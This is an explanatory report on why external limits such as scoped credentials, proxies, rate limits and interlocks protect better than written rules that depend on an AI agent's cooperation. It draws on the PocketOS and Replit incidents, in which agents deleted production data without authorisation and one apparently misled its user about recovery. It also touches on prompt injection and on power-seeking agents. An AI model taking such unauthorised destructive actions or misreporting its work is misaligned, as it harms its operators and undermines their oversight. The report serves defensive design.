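# Externally enforced limits and safeguards that depend on an AI agent's cooperation

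## What separates an externally enforced limit from a safeguard that needs the agent's cooperation?

An AI agent is an AI system that can use tools to take actions such as running code, sending messages or moving money, whereas an ordinary chatbot only returns text. The people who deploy agents guard against bad actions in two broad ways. They can restrict what the agent is able to do, for instance by giving it a password that opens only some systems. They can also rely on the agent to behave well, by telling it to ask before it deletes anything and to report honestly on its work afterwards. Most deployments use both, and it is easy to mistake one for the other until something goes wrong.

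### The PocketOS deletion

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental businesses use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. The agent was Cursor, an AI coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Most of the detail comes from an interested party, the company's founder Jer Crane, who described the events in a long post on X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, while the outage was still going on. Mahmoud Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives the account of Railway, the cloud company that hosted the database. The two accounts agree on the core events but disagree about the token that the agent used.

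The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate area where developers test changes before customers see them. It ran into a mismatch in credentials, the keys, tokens or passwords that prove a right to act on a system. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a unit of storage on Railway. To do this, it used a token it found in a file unrelated to the task, which Crane had created to add and remove web domains. One request to Railway's API, the interface through which programs send commands to the service, deleted the volume and the backups attached to it. Crane says this took nine seconds.

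When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the cloud volume, it wrote what he calls a confession. It quoted a standing instruction against "destructive/irreversible git commands" that the user had not explicitly requested, and another against guessing, and listed both among the rules it had broken. Crane reports that these match his own project rules and Cursor's documented system prompt (the standing instructions that a model receives before any request). Taken literally, the first rule did not cover this case, because git is a tool for tracking versions of code and deleting a cloud volume is not a git command. The confession also deserves less weight than the headlines gave it. The model wrote it after the event in reply to a pointed question, so it is decent evidence of which rules the model had been given but poor evidence of why the deletion happened.

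In *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds*, Farrant (2026) wrote that the agent had disregarded a safeguard "preventing" destructive commands, but the safeguard was a rule with no means of preventing them.

A narrower token could have enforced a limit. Crane complains that nobody can restrict Railway's tokens by operation, environment or resource, which in effect makes each one a master key. Abdelwahab disputes this, saying that Railway offers tokens for an account, a workspace or a project, and that a user can narrow a project token to a single environment. He says Crane's token had the widest reach, but grants that Railway's process for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious. Both men may be partly right. The token levels Abdelwahab lists restrict where a token works but not which actions it permits, and this job called for a token that could only change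 domains. Railway does offer finer permissions through a separate route, for outside apps acting on a user's behalf.

A confirmation step or a delay would also have helped. Railway's dashboard already held volume deletions for 48 hours, during which the user could undo them, but the agent's request went to an older API endpoint that deleted immediately. Railway has since extended the delay to the API.

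Separate backups existed, though Crane did not know it. He had read in Railway's documentation that wiping a volume deletes its backups, and he wrote that his newest usable copy was three months old. Early coverage, such as The Indian Express's *No warning, no confirmation*, therefore reported a partial restoration with large gaps. Those reports are now out of date. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, quotes Crane as saying that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, got the data restored within 30 minutes of finding out, and Cooper confirmed the timing. Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all of its data back, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the recovery as "apparently in full". These accounts all come from the two companies involved, but the companies had been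 quarrelling in public days earlier, so their agreement adds some credibility. The data apparently came from off-site copies that Railway keeps in case of disaster. PocketOS still had an outage of more than 30 hours.

So the written rules failed, and what saved the company was a copy of the data that the agent's request could not reach.

### Affordances, and a range of agents

An external limit is enforced by something other than the agent, and it holds whatever the agent intends. A cooperative safeguard works only if the agent is honest, careful or aware of its own limitations. An off-site copy is an external limit, although it reduces the damage from a destructive action rather than preventing the action. An instruction not to run destructive commands is a cooperative safeguard.

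An affordance is an action that the agent's tools, access and surroundings make possible. Deleting the production volume was an affordance of the PocketOS agent, though nobody had meant to grant it, because a token with broad permissions had been left in a file and the endpoint acted immediately. External limits remove affordances or cap the damage they can do, while cooperative safeguards leave them in place and influence which ones the agent chooses.

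Security engineers have an old rule called least privilege, which says that a program should get only the access its current task needs. A legal commentary on Mondaq treats the PocketOS token as a plain breach of this rule, and adds that no employee or contractor should have had that power either. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a research agenda from Google DeepMind, expect that developers will be able to restrict access more finely for AI systems than for staff, because AI systems will probably do more specialised work.

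The value of a cooperative safeguard depends on the agent. A reckless agent causes harm by pursuing its task carelessly or exceeding its authority, without a plan to defeat oversight. A strategic agent anticipates what its overseers will do and chooses when to comply, misreport or wait to achieve its own aims. On the available evidence, the PocketOS agent was reckless. It took a credential it should not have used, but it made no visible attempt to hide this and gave a damning account of its actions when asked.

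Externally enforced limits and safeguards that need the agent's cooperation are two ends of a range, and some cases are hard to place on it. Fortune (2025) reported one from July 2025, in which an agent on the coding platform Replit wiped a database it was managing for the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin. The agent did this during a declared "code and action freeze" and despite explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval. It then appeared to mislead Lemkin about whether he could recover the data. A false statement like this could be an honest error about how the recovery function worked or the start of something worse, and the conversation alone is not enough to tell which.

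In a series of essays on the alignment problem, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers how people could build very capable AI agents without losing control of them. He gives a more careful picture of what separates the two ends by listing what an agent needs before it will seek power against its developers' wishes. Its plans have to drive its behaviour, and it has to stick to them long enough to carry them out. It has to understand its situation well enough to see the opportunity. It also has to care about outcomes in the world over a long enough horizon. An agent with ten minutes to finish a coding task, for example, may have no time to break into extra computers, even if they would be useful. Finally, going rogue has to look better to the agent than its best alternative, given how likely failure is and how bad it would be.

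Most of these ingredients come in degrees, and an agent can have some without the others. Dishonesty, for example, does not imply the rest. Carlsmith points out in *Giving AIs safe motivations* that flawed training might produce an AI that sometimes lies, cheats on its tasks or seeks access it should not have, but that such an AI is still some way from one that would try to take over the world at the first chance.

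### A test for telling the two kinds apart

A safeguard is an external limit if it would still work when the agent wanted the bad outcome and had exactly the tools and access the agent has now. Otherwise, the safeguard is cooperative. "Wanted" here means that the agent's behaviour steers towards the outcome, and does not imply that the agent has an inner life.

A limit that stops an agent from deliberately deleting a database also stops one that is about to delete it by accident. An instruction may restrain a careful agent but do nothing about a hostile one. People can therefore rely on the limit without first determining whether the agent is careful or hostile. Shah and colleagues take the same approach, borrowed from computer security, when they propose treating a model as an "untrusted insider", roughly as a bank treats a teller. They also describe a laboratory test called a control evaluation,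 in which testers prompt or retrain a model to try to cause a harmless stand-in for the harm, then observe how often it succeeds against the safeguards. The result is only as good as the testers' effort, which is a weakness if the agent is more inventive than they are.

The table applies the test to ten common safeguards.

| Safeguard | What makes it work | If the agent wanted the bad outcome | Kind |
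|---|---|---|---|
| Scoped credential (a key that covers only named actions) | The service checks the key at each request | Still works, unless a broader key lies within reach | External |
| Network block | A firewall outside the agent drops the traffic | Still works on the routes it covers | External |
| Spending cap | The bank or platform refuses payments above the cap | Still works, though the agent can waste everything below the cap | External |
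| Interlock (a device that makes a dangerous state physically impossible unless set conditions hold) | Hardware | Still works, unless the agent can fake the conditions | External |
| Written rule | The agent follows it | Fails | Cooperative |
| Flagged uncertainty | The agent notices its doubt and states it | Fails | Cooperative |
| Asking first | The agent chooses to stop and ask | Fails | Cooperative |
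| Completion report (the agent's own account of what it did and whether it succeeded) | The agent tells the truth | Fails | Cooperative |
| Human approval | Software holds the action until a person permits it | The hold still works; the person's judgement may rest on what the agent told them | Between the two |
| Activity log | A recorder notes each action | Works only if the agent cannot write to the log | External on that condition |

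A safeguard can pass the test and still offer little protection. A $10,000 cap that works perfectly still permits a $10,000 loss, and it does nothing to prevent the deletion of a database. The test also applies to the safeguard as built, on every route to the harm. Railway's 48-hour delay was a sound external limit on the dashboard, but it did not exist on the endpoint the agent called.

A written rule fails because once the model issues a command, nothing compares the command with the rule. The model receives the rule as text along with the rest of its input, and the rule makes some outputs less likely. Abdelwahab similarly describes Railway's API as running the operation a client requests once the client has proved its identity. Crane's summary, "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing", seems right.

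Training can make a model follow such rules more often. Shah and colleagues suggest training models to inform the user of their actions and to check in before any important, irreversible step. This is probably worth doing, but the agent can still break a rule it usually obeys. Moving the rule into code outside the agent turns it into an externally enforced limit, so that the service will not delete a volume until the account holder confirms.

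A safeguard's name is a poor guide to which kind it is. Lemkin's freeze sounds like an enforced limit, but the agent's commands still ran, so for that agent it was an instruction. Crane cites Cursor's Plan Mode, which the company markets as restricting an agent to read-only operations until the user approves. He reports that a Cursor team member admitted in December 2025 to a critical bug in Plan Mode's enforcement, after an agent had deleted files and ended processes despite an explicit order to halt. Plan Mode was designed as an external limit, but the software that enforced it was defective.

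Crane wants destructive operations to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself. His first example is typing the name of the volume, but an agent that can send a delete request can also type a name. His other examples, a text message or an email, work better if the agent has no access to the phone or the inbox. Even then, the person who replies has to judge the request, perhaps from the agent's own description of it, so human approval falls between an externally enforced limit and a safeguard that needs the agent's cooperation.

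The log is the other row with a condition attached. A log is no more reliable than a completion report if the agent can delete or add entries, or if it only collects the agent's own notes on its progress. A log that the receiving service keeps, and that the agent can't change, records the requests themselves. The PocketOS case has both kinds of evidence. The deletion command, which Crane and Abdelwahab reproduce in the same form, establishes what the agent did, while the agent's confession is only its account of why. Even a reliable log prevents harm only if somebody reads it in time to act, and in the PocketOS case they would have had nine seconds.

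Cooperative safeguards can fail even with a well-meaning agent, because an honest agent can't report uncertainty it doesn't recognize. The PocketOS agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. If that is accurate, an instruction to flag uncertainty would have helped only if the agent had recognized at the time that it was guessing.

### Motivations and options, models and systems

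Carlsmith draws a similar distinction between motivation control, in which developers shape what an AI agent is trying to do, and option control, in which they shape the options open to it. External limits are a form of option control, but option control is broader because it includes making honest work more attractive to the agent as well as closing off the alternatives. Cooperative safeguards rely on motivation control, but good motives are not enough. The agent also has to recognize when it doesn't know something, as the guess about staging shows.

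*Giving AIs safe motivations* explains why a safeguard that needs the agent's cooperation is hard to test. Developers who rely on an agent's motivations give it options that it could use to do serious harm, and count on it to reject them. In the worst cases they can't test this directly, because the only true test is to offer the real option and see what happens. They have to train and test the agent where mistakes are harmless and hope that the behaviour carries over, a problem that Carlsmith calls "generalization without room for mistakes". An external limit is easier to check, because an engineer can try to delete a dummy volume with a domain token and see whether the service refuses.

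Carlsmith still sees a role for an AI's motivations in keeping it safe. He can be quite confident that his best friend would not kill him given the chance, although the friend has never had the chance. He also thinks researchers can study AI behaviour far more thoroughly than anyone has studied human behaviour, since they can run a model through huge numbers of harmless situations at low cost. He complains that the debate dwells on the extremes, either an AI that people could trust with any amount of power or restrictions that would hold against the worst possible motives. Human societies keep people safe both by making crime difficult and by teaching children that it is wrong, and he expects a similar mixture to remain useful for AI.

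Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind divide defences by location. The first line is in the model, where better oversight and training aim to produce an AI that pursues the intended goals. The second is in the surrounding system, where monitoring and access control aim to limit the harm if the first line fails. In most cases the system-level measures are external limits and the model-level ones support cooperation, but there are exceptions. A system prompt is outside the model but works only if the model follows it. Capability suppression, which removes a dangerous skill from the model, is inside the model but would work whatever the model's goals, though Shah and colleagues note that nobody has yet made it work well. A monitor that is itself an AI model is a system-level defence, but they warn that it might also be misaligned and choose not to report what it sees.

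The same agenda separates mistakes, where the AI does not know that its output will lead to harm, from misalignment, where it knowingly acts against the developer's intent. Recklessness can involve both. If the PocketOS agent believed that it was deleting a staging volume, the loss of the production data was a mistake. If it also recognised that nobody had authorised any deletion, part of what it did was misalignment in DeepMind's broad sense, which includes harm that the AI makes no attempt to hide. The agent's confession supports both readings. A token that covered only domain changes would have blocked the request in either case.

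## How do externally enforced limits work, and how much harm does each allow?

External limits are possible because a language model only produces text. Another program has to turn that text into an action, so something outside the model can always block the action first. How much harm the agent can still do depends on which actions get through and whether it can bypass the block.

### From request to effect

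Suppose an online shop runs a customer service agent that can issue refunds, and a customer complains about a broken vase. The model writes a structured request that names the refund tool and gives an order number and an amount, say $140. No money moves until the harness, the program that runs the model and handles its tool calls, acts on the request. In the simplest set-up, the harness attaches the shop's credential and forwards the request to the payment company. The company's servers check that the credential is valid and pay the refund, but no step checks whether this agent should be making it.

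A permission check goes between the harness and the payment company. It is code outside the agent that allows or refuses each requested action by a fixed policy. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed design for one that uses a proxy, a program that every request and response has to pass through. The proxy first establishes which agent is calling. The platform supplies this identity separately from the request, because an agent that could state its own identity could claim one with wider permissions. The proxy then translates the request into terms that a policy can refer to, such as the action, the record and the values, and looks for a rule that permits it. The owner of the data sets the maximum permissions for any agent, and the people who build a particular agent can narrow them but can't widen them.

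The proxy can permit the request, refuse it or hold it for an outside decision. If nobody decides in time, the proxy refuses the held request. It can also narrow a permitted request, for example by restricting a search to one project or capping the number of records returned. The proxy then sends the request to the service, using a credential that the agent never sees. The response comes back through the proxy, which removes forbidden records and fields before the model reads it. This filtering matters because text in a model's input can influence its next request. Attackers exploit that through prompt injection, planting instructions in material that the agent will read, such as a customer's complaint.

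The shop's policy might permit refunds of up to $200, on orders that exist, to the card used for the purchase. The check doesn't depend on the agent's reasons, so nobody can get an exception by persuasion. For the same reason, it allows a $140 refund for an undamaged vase.

### What a permission check has to get right

The idea is much older than AI agents. The US Air Force asked a panel how people with different security clearances could safely share one computer, and Anderson (1972) reported the panel's work in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*. The hard case was a malicious user who already had legitimate access. Anderson complained that the designers of existing systems had assumed a friendly environment, so their controls were meant "to contain accidents or errors". In this report's terms, they had planned for reckless users but not strategic ones.

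The panel proposed the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. Anderson set three requirements for it. The mechanism must always be invoked, because any program that can skip it becomes part of the security machinery and needs the same scrutiny. It must be tamper-proof, because a user who could alter it could remove the protection. And it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

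Anderson showed how a real system failed all three requirements. On one Honeywell machine, the hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but it suspended that check whenever the operating system did work on the program's behalf. Treating the operating system as the monitor did not help, because it and its supporting software contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify, and testers had repeatedly broken into it. Anderson was also sceptical of relying on such testers, because when they fail to break in, the system's security is still unknown. The size requirement therefore matters as much as the other two.

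All three requirements apply to agents. The PocketOS deletion used an endpoint that the 48-hour delay did not cover, so that check was not always invoked. Tampering is a risk with coding agents because an agent with a command line may be able to edit the file that lists its own permissions if that file is on the same machine under the same user account. A thirty-line policy is small enough for an engineer to read and test every branch, though the code that applies it needs checking too. Nobody can check a second language model that judges requests as thoroughly, so such a model may be useful but is not a reference monitor in Anderson's sense.

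By the mid-1970s computer scientists had also developed design principles for protection mechanisms. One is least privilege, which limits the damage from a mistake and reduces the number of programs that investigators have to examine afterwards. Another is denial by default, under which an action goes ahead only if a rule permits it. This makes mistakes in the policy easier to notice, because forgetting to permit a harmless action stops the agent's work and somebody complains, whereas leaving an action off a list of forbidden ones causes no visible problem until the agent takes that action.

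Complete mediation extends Anderson's first requirement to every access, including those during start-up, recovery and maintenance. It is a reason to be wary of software that saves time by reusing earlier approvals, which is a common shortcut. If an administrator revokes an agent's permission at noon and the proxy still relies on an approval from the morning, the revocation has no effect until that approval expires.

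Separation of privilege requires two parties to approve an action, just as a bank's safe-deposit box requires two keys held by different people, so a single error or deception isn't enough to authorize it. For example, a company might let an agent request the deletion of a backup but require a second account, which the agent can't use, to approve the deletion.

### Credentials, and who holds them

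If an agent gets around the permission check, it can still do whatever its credential allows, which is why credentials should be narrow even when a good proxy is in place. They should also be short-lived, so that a copy left in a log or forgotten file soon stops working.

*The Agent Access Model*, a design by Silverlock published on the blog of the network company Cloudflare, ties an agent's access to its task. When an agent starts a job, a broker issues a credential that records which agent is acting, for whom and on what task. The credential might allow the agent to read three named tables for ten minutes, and the system refuses everything else. The agent can't negotiate for more access while the task is running. Wider access requires a new task with a new authorisation.

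The secret should also stay outside the agent's process, meaning anywhere the model or the code it runs can read. A proxy can enforce its decisions only if the agent can't read the secret and use it to contact the service directly. An agent that can read the secret may also leak it accidentally, for example by printing it in an error report or by following an instruction that an attacker planted in a web page. In Silverlock's design, the token works only with a separate key that the harness holds and the model never receives, so a stolen token is useless by itself. However, the proof in the underlying standard covers a request's method and address but not its contents, so a refund could pass the check at $140 and go out at $1,400. To prevent this, the harness has to fix the whole request before the check and then send exactly that version.

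Silverlock also wants an agent's permissions to shrink during the task. He describes an agent that fetches a report from a payment processor every night, compares it with two ledgers and posts a summary to the finance team. Before the report reaches the model, the system withdraws the agent's ability to contact the processor again or to open a support case with it. One of the ledgers contains a planted instruction to attach the full account history to a support case. The agent tries, but the harness blocks the attempt, and the network would separately block a direct connection. The example is invented and comes from a vendor, so it illustrates the design but doesn't test it. Silverlock concedes that data could still leak through a compromised destination that the policy approves, or along a route that the controls don't cover. He also doubts that anyone can yet build the full design for an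 agent shared by several people with different rights, where an answer drawn from one person's data could reach another.

Limiting an agent's scope does not prevent harm within that scope. Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, ran 1,350 trials of an external monitor around agents that could delete files. In 750 of them, the monitor rejected forged or altered records before any model saw them. Across all the trials, no file outside a token's scope was deleted, despite 83 attempts. In 34 of those attempts, the path contained a link leading out of the permitted folder, which a check of the path's text alone would have missed. But when an intermediary held a valid token, it induced deletions inside the permitted scope in 31 of 42 trials. The monitor could not determine whether a permitted deletion was a good idea. Leong calls the experiment a check that the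 code works as designed, so it does not estimate how well the code would withstand an inventive attacker. Leong has also withdrawn several claims from an earlier version of the paper.

### How much does moving the rule outside the model help?

*Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) compared a written rule with an external check on the same tasks. The agents used the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for finding and calling tools. Uppala assembled 507 tools modelled on real services and wrote 200 tasks to tempt an agent from one department into using another department's tool. A quarter of the tasks named the forbidden operation, a quarter only implied it, a quarter claimed special authority, and a quarter led up to the forbidden step with a harmless one.

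Each model had to choose a tool. In one condition, it saw both departments' tools and received no guidance. In another, it saw the same tools with a list of the ones it was allowed to use and an instruction to use only those. In the last, a proxy removed the other department's tools before the model saw anything. The table shows the share of tasks in which the model chose a forbidden tool.

| Model | No guidance | Explicit list of allowed tools | Proxy |
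|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The paper's abstract mixes up the first two columns. It reports that models chose forbidden tools in 48 to 68% of cases "even when explicitly instructed not to", but those are the rates with no instruction. The written list greatly reduced forbidden choices for two of the models but only slightly for Qwen. Claims of authority worked best on Haiku. When a supposed chief financial officer demanded an urgent $5,000 refund, Haiku picked the refund tool although it was acting as an analytics agent. Across all the claims of authority, it chose a forbidden tool 96% of the time without guidance and 22% of the time with the list.

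The zeros in the last column could be predicted without an experiment, since a model can't choose a tool it isn't offered. A model can still name a tool it hasn't been shown, so the proxy also checks each call when it arrives.

The middle column probably overstates how often a written list fails in practice, at least for Haiku, because Uppala forced the models to call some tool and they could not decline. A follow-up removed this constraint and gave the models 100 requests that their permitted tools could not satisfy. With only the written list to guide it, Haiku made no call in 99% of cases, compared with 35% for Qwen and 13% for Llama. These requests differed from the adversarial tasks, so the follow-up doesn't overturn the first result. Still, it is closer to what a deployer wants to know, which is how Haiku behaves when it is free to refuse, and the list did well there. All three models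 are also small by 2026 standards, and Uppala tried only one wording of the rule. Even with these limits, the results show that compliance varied widely between models in ways that were hard to predict, and that the proxy's protection did not depend on which model was behind it.

For this protection, Uppala assumes that nobody has stolen the key that signs the agents' identities or tampered with the list of tools. The proxy also does not stop an agent from handing its task to a second agent with wider permissions.

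Millstone and colleagues tested models on tasks closer to office work. They ran 71 tasks on imitations of Jira and ServiceNow, two systems that companies use to track work and support requests, and chose tasks where a policy would usually need to intervene. Four models from Anthropic and OpenAI attempted each task three times in each main condition. Including side comparisons, the experiment had 3,621 trials. A trial counted as a failure if protected data reached the model, an exact protected value appeared in the answer, or a forbidden change went through. The researchers read these outcomes from logs, and used Claude Opus 4.8 as a judge for the last two rows of the table.

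| Outcome | No rules | Six written rules | Written rules and proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the failures | 63.3% | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| Protected data reached the model | 55.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| Exact protected value in the answer | 27.5% | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| Forbidden change completed | 8.1% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Requested task fulfilled, allowed or not | 83.2% | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| Allowed work done without a failure or leak | 19.1% | 22.0% | 58.9% |

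The written rules made the agents more discreet in their answers but did little to stop them from reading secrets. An agent that left a secret out of its reply had usually already read it. When Millstone and colleagues gave each family of related tasks equal weight, the proxy reduced failures by 41.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 27.7 to 54.9), which is a large effect but smaller than the raw rates suggest.

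The fall in fulfilled tasks from 79.1% to 60.9% is partly a real loss and partly intended. The policy was supposed to refuse ten of the 71 tasks and hold two more, and the judge counted all twelve as unfulfilled. The agents' fulfilment rate was 71.7% on the 54 tasks where the proxy was supposed to trim the request or the response, and 90.0% on the five it was supposed to leave alone. Millstone and colleagues acknowledge that five tasks are too few to show how often such a proxy would interfere with ordinary work.

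They also had another model attack the agents on 20 tasks, rephrasing its request after each reply. The attacking model caused a failure in 173 of 231 completed runs with written rules alone and in 2 of 227 with the proxy. It did not know the policy and did not try to probe the proxy's code, so a determined attacker might succeed more often.

Removing data from a response does not stop an agent from inferring it. In four of 1,065 trials with the proxy, the agent's answer contained an exact email address that the proxy had hidden. The agent had worked it out from a visible name and the company's usual address format. In another trial, an agent searched repeatedly on a hidden field, narrowing the search each time, and reported how many records matched. Each search was allowed, but the counts together revealed part of the hidden value.

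The guarantees also depend on assumptions that might not hold in a deployment. Every request and response has to pass through the proxy, and the proxy has to parse every part of each one. When it adds a restriction to an agent's search, the service has to apply both the restriction and the original search terms. That last assumption failed during the experiment. Because of a defect, the imitation services mishandled the combined search in 116 trials of the main comparison, and in 65 of them the search became broader than intended. The defect shows that a sound policy can fail because of a component its author never examined, although the result hardly changes without those trials (40.5 points instead of 41.2). All the researchers work at Redpanda Data, which runs a production version of the design, and they tested only a simplified prototype.

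The prototype checked each call separately. Millstone and colleagues designed a rule for cumulative totals but did not test it. Without such a rule, an agent can do a lot of damage through actions that are each acceptable on their own.

### The most that a rate limit lets through

A rate limit caps the number of actions, or the amount of money or data, allowed in a given time. In a common version, a bucket holds at most *B* permits and refills at *r* permits an hour, and each action uses one. *B* is the burst, the number of actions the agent can take at once when the bucket is full.

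Suppose that somebody reviews the agent's actions every *T* hours and would stop it on finding a problem. At the start of that interval the bucket holds at most *B* permits, and over the interval it gains at most *rT* more. The agent can therefore take at most *B* + *rT* actions before the review. If no single action can do more than *h* of harm, the total harm is at most

*h*(*B* + *rT*).

Nothing in this derivation refers to what the agent wants or how capable it is.

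The shop might cap each refund at $200, allow a burst of 5 and a rate of 10 an hour, and have someone review the refunds every 12 hours. The agent can then issue at most 5 + 10 × 12 = 125 refunds between reviews, worth at most $25,000. If it uses every permit but wrongly issues only 1% of its refunds, it makes 1.25 mistakes on average between reviews, which costs the shop about $250 even if each one is for the full $200. A shop that sets its limits by looking at past losses will see figures like $250, even though the limits allow a loss a hundred times as large.

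Separate caps add up, so twenty agents could together lose $500,000 between reviews. This could easily happen if they all run the same model and all read the same planted instruction. A single shared cap on the original terms would bring the maximum back to $25,000, but each agent could then issue only one refund every two hours on average. The shop could instead set a shared burst of 25 refunds and a shared rate of 50 an hour, which would allow 625 refunds, or $125,000, between reviews. That is enough if the agents are rarely all busy at once. A shared cap also needs careful software, because two simultaneous requests might both read the same remaining balance and both go through.

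The review interval is often the easiest number to change. Hourly reviews would cut the single agent's maximum to 15 refunds and $3,000 without slowing legitimate work, while a lower rate would delay customers who are owed money. Even under constant monitoring, the agent could still issue a burst of refunds, worth $1,000 here. But *T* is the time until somebody stops the agent, which may be longer than the review interval because a wrongful refund may look just like a proper one. If the reviewer misses the problem the first time and catches it 12 hours later, the maximum rises to 245 refunds and $49,000.

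The formula also needs a real value for *h*. The shop has one because software enforces the $200 cap on each refund. There is no comparable figure for deleting a production database or sending a customer list to a stranger. The first such action does nearly all the damage, so limiting later ones doesn't help. These actions need to be refused or made reversible.

### Delays and reversible deletion

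A delay gives people time to cancel an action before it takes effect. It protects only if someone notices in time, so it has to be longer than the gap between reviews plus the time needed to respond. With a 48-hour delay, a deletion that an agent requests at 6 p.m. on Friday becomes final at 6 p.m. on Sunday, before staff who work Monday to Friday have had a chance to review it.

If a reviewer doesn't respond before the time runs out, a held request in the design by Millstone and colleagues is refused and the company loses some work, whereas a delayed deletion goes ahead and the company loses the data. Delayed deletion is more convenient because routine deletions need no attention, and it is reasonable where people reliably read the alerts. Holding requests is safer for data that a company can't replace.

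Reversible deletion, which engineers usually call soft deletion, marks data as deleted and hides it but keeps it in storage until a separate process permanently erases it some weeks later. The agent must not have permission to run that process or shorten the waiting period, because it could then erase data in two steps. Overwriting must also be reversible. An agent that can't delete a file may still be able to replace its contents with an empty page, which does as much harm unless the storage system keeps earlier versions.

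After a successful recovery, the remaining harm is mostly lost time, which can still be expensive for a business whose customers are waiting. The company also pays for storage, and privacy law may require it to erase someone's data promptly. Storage systems can't reverse every action. A company can hold outgoing emails for ten minutes, but it can't take back the information once a stranger has read one. Banks can recall some payments if they act quickly.

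### Interlocks and the Therac-25

An agent that controls a machine may physically injure someone, and there may be no time for a review. Engineers faced this problem long before AI agents existed. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) examines a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987. Some of the patients died and others were seriously injured. Only 11 of the machines were in use, according to Feitelson's lecture slides on the paper, which have the same title.

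The Therac-25 could treat a patient with a weak beam of electrons or with X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired a far stronger electron beam at a metal target in front of the patient. Firing the strong beam without the target in place was extremely dangerous. Earlier models had hardware interlocks to prevent this, but on the Therac-25 the manufacturer left much of this work to software checks. The software contained race conditions, which are errors that appear only when events happen in a particular order or at a particular speed. In Tyler, Texas, an operator entered the wrong mode and quickly corrected it, but the software registered only part of the correction. The machine then fired the strong beam while set up for the weak one.

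The Therac-20, an older model, allows something close to a controlled comparison. According to *The Therac-25 Incidents*, it contained the same software error that led to the deaths in Tyler, but its hardware interlocks limited the consequences. The interlocks also made the error easy to overlook, so the older machine's good operating record was weak evidence that its software was safe to use without them.

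After the accidents, the manufacturer's repair plan included a circuit that detects an unsafe level of radiation and shuts off the beam after a single pulse. Leveson and Turner describe it as an independent safety mechanism against a wide range of hardware failures and software errors. In the rate-limit formula, the circuit allows a burst of one and a refill rate of zero until somebody resets the machine, so the harm is at most one pulse, whatever the cause.

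An interlock can catch failures that a permission check can't, because it responds to the physical state of the machine rather than only to the command. Suppose that an agent running a chemistry experiment requests that a flask be heated to 60°C. The permission check approves the request because 60°C is within the allowed range. If a relay then sticks and the heater stays on, the flask will boil dry even though every command in the log looks correct. A thermal cutoff wired into the heater's power supply cuts the power at a set temperature, whether the cause is the relay, a programming error or a decision by the agent. It is also simple enough for a technician to test completely, which meets the hardest of Anderson's requirements.

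This works only if the interlock is separate from what the agent controls. It needs its own sensor, because an agent that can recalibrate a shared thermometer can also change the temperature at which the cutoff operates. A person should have to reset it at the machine. Such independence is easy to lose over the years. Leveson observed in *The Therac-25*, an article written three decades after the accidents, that where hardware backups survive, software often controls them. A laboratory can test this independence by disconnecting the agent's computer and checking whether the cutoff still trips.

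An interlock protects only against the dangerous states that its designers thought of. A cutoff at 90°C does nothing about a reaction that produces a toxic gas at 40°C, and a locked centrifuge lid doesn't control what is in the tubes. Harm can also build up from steps that are each within the limit, as it does with refunds. A pump limited to 5 millilitres at a time can empty a one-litre bottle in 200 steps. The laboratory could put a rate limit on the pump, or fill the bottle each morning with only what the day's work requires.

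## How well do AI agents flag uncertainty and ask before risky actions?

An agent can still do harm within external limits, as the refund agent could within its caps. If it notices when it might be wrong and asks before acting, it can prevent some of that harm, including mistakes that nobody foresaw when the limits were set. But it has to recognise the risk, and current agents are not very good at that.

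### When a question is worth its cost

Suppose an agent is about to act. Let *p* be the chance that the action is a mistake and *L* the loss if it is. Going ahead costs *pL* on average. Asking costs *c*, which is mostly somebody's time. If the answer always catches a mistake, the agent should ask when

*pL* > *c*.

Suppose an agent is about to delete what looks like an old folder of customer records. There is a 2% chance that the company still needs the folder, losing it would cost $50,000, and asking would cost $20. The expected loss from deleting it is $1,000, far more than $20, so the agent should ask. If the agent puts the chance at 0.01%, it calculates an expected loss of $5 and deletes the folder without asking. The agent was right to compare the expected loss with the cost of asking, but because its estimate was wrong, the company is on average $980 worse off than if it had asked.

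The break-even chance is *c*/*L*, which is 0.04% here. An underestimate does harm only if it falls below that figure. An agent that puts the chance at 0.5%, a quarter of the true figure, still expects to lose $250 and so asks. If the folder were worth only $2,000, the break-even chance would be 1%, and the same agent would wrongly go ahead. So an agent that moderately underestimates risk may still ask before the worst actions, provided that it recognises how bad they are.

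The PocketOS agent apparently did not, since its guess that only staging was at risk would have made *L* look close to zero.

The cost of asking is also hard to estimate, because each question affects how people treat the next one. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who get many requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. If the person catches only a fraction *q* of the mistakes, the agent should ask when *qpL* > *c*. In the folder example, asking a person who catches half of them still saves $500 on average and costs $20. But an agent that asks about everything lowers *q*, so its important questions prevent fewer mistakes.

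Small probabilities are also hard to check. To show with 95% confidence that an agent errs in fewer than 0.04% of such deletions, a tester would need about 7,500 trials with no errors. Researchers have mostly studied whether an agent can predict that it will complete a task, which is easier to measure.

### Measuring what an agent knows about its own limits

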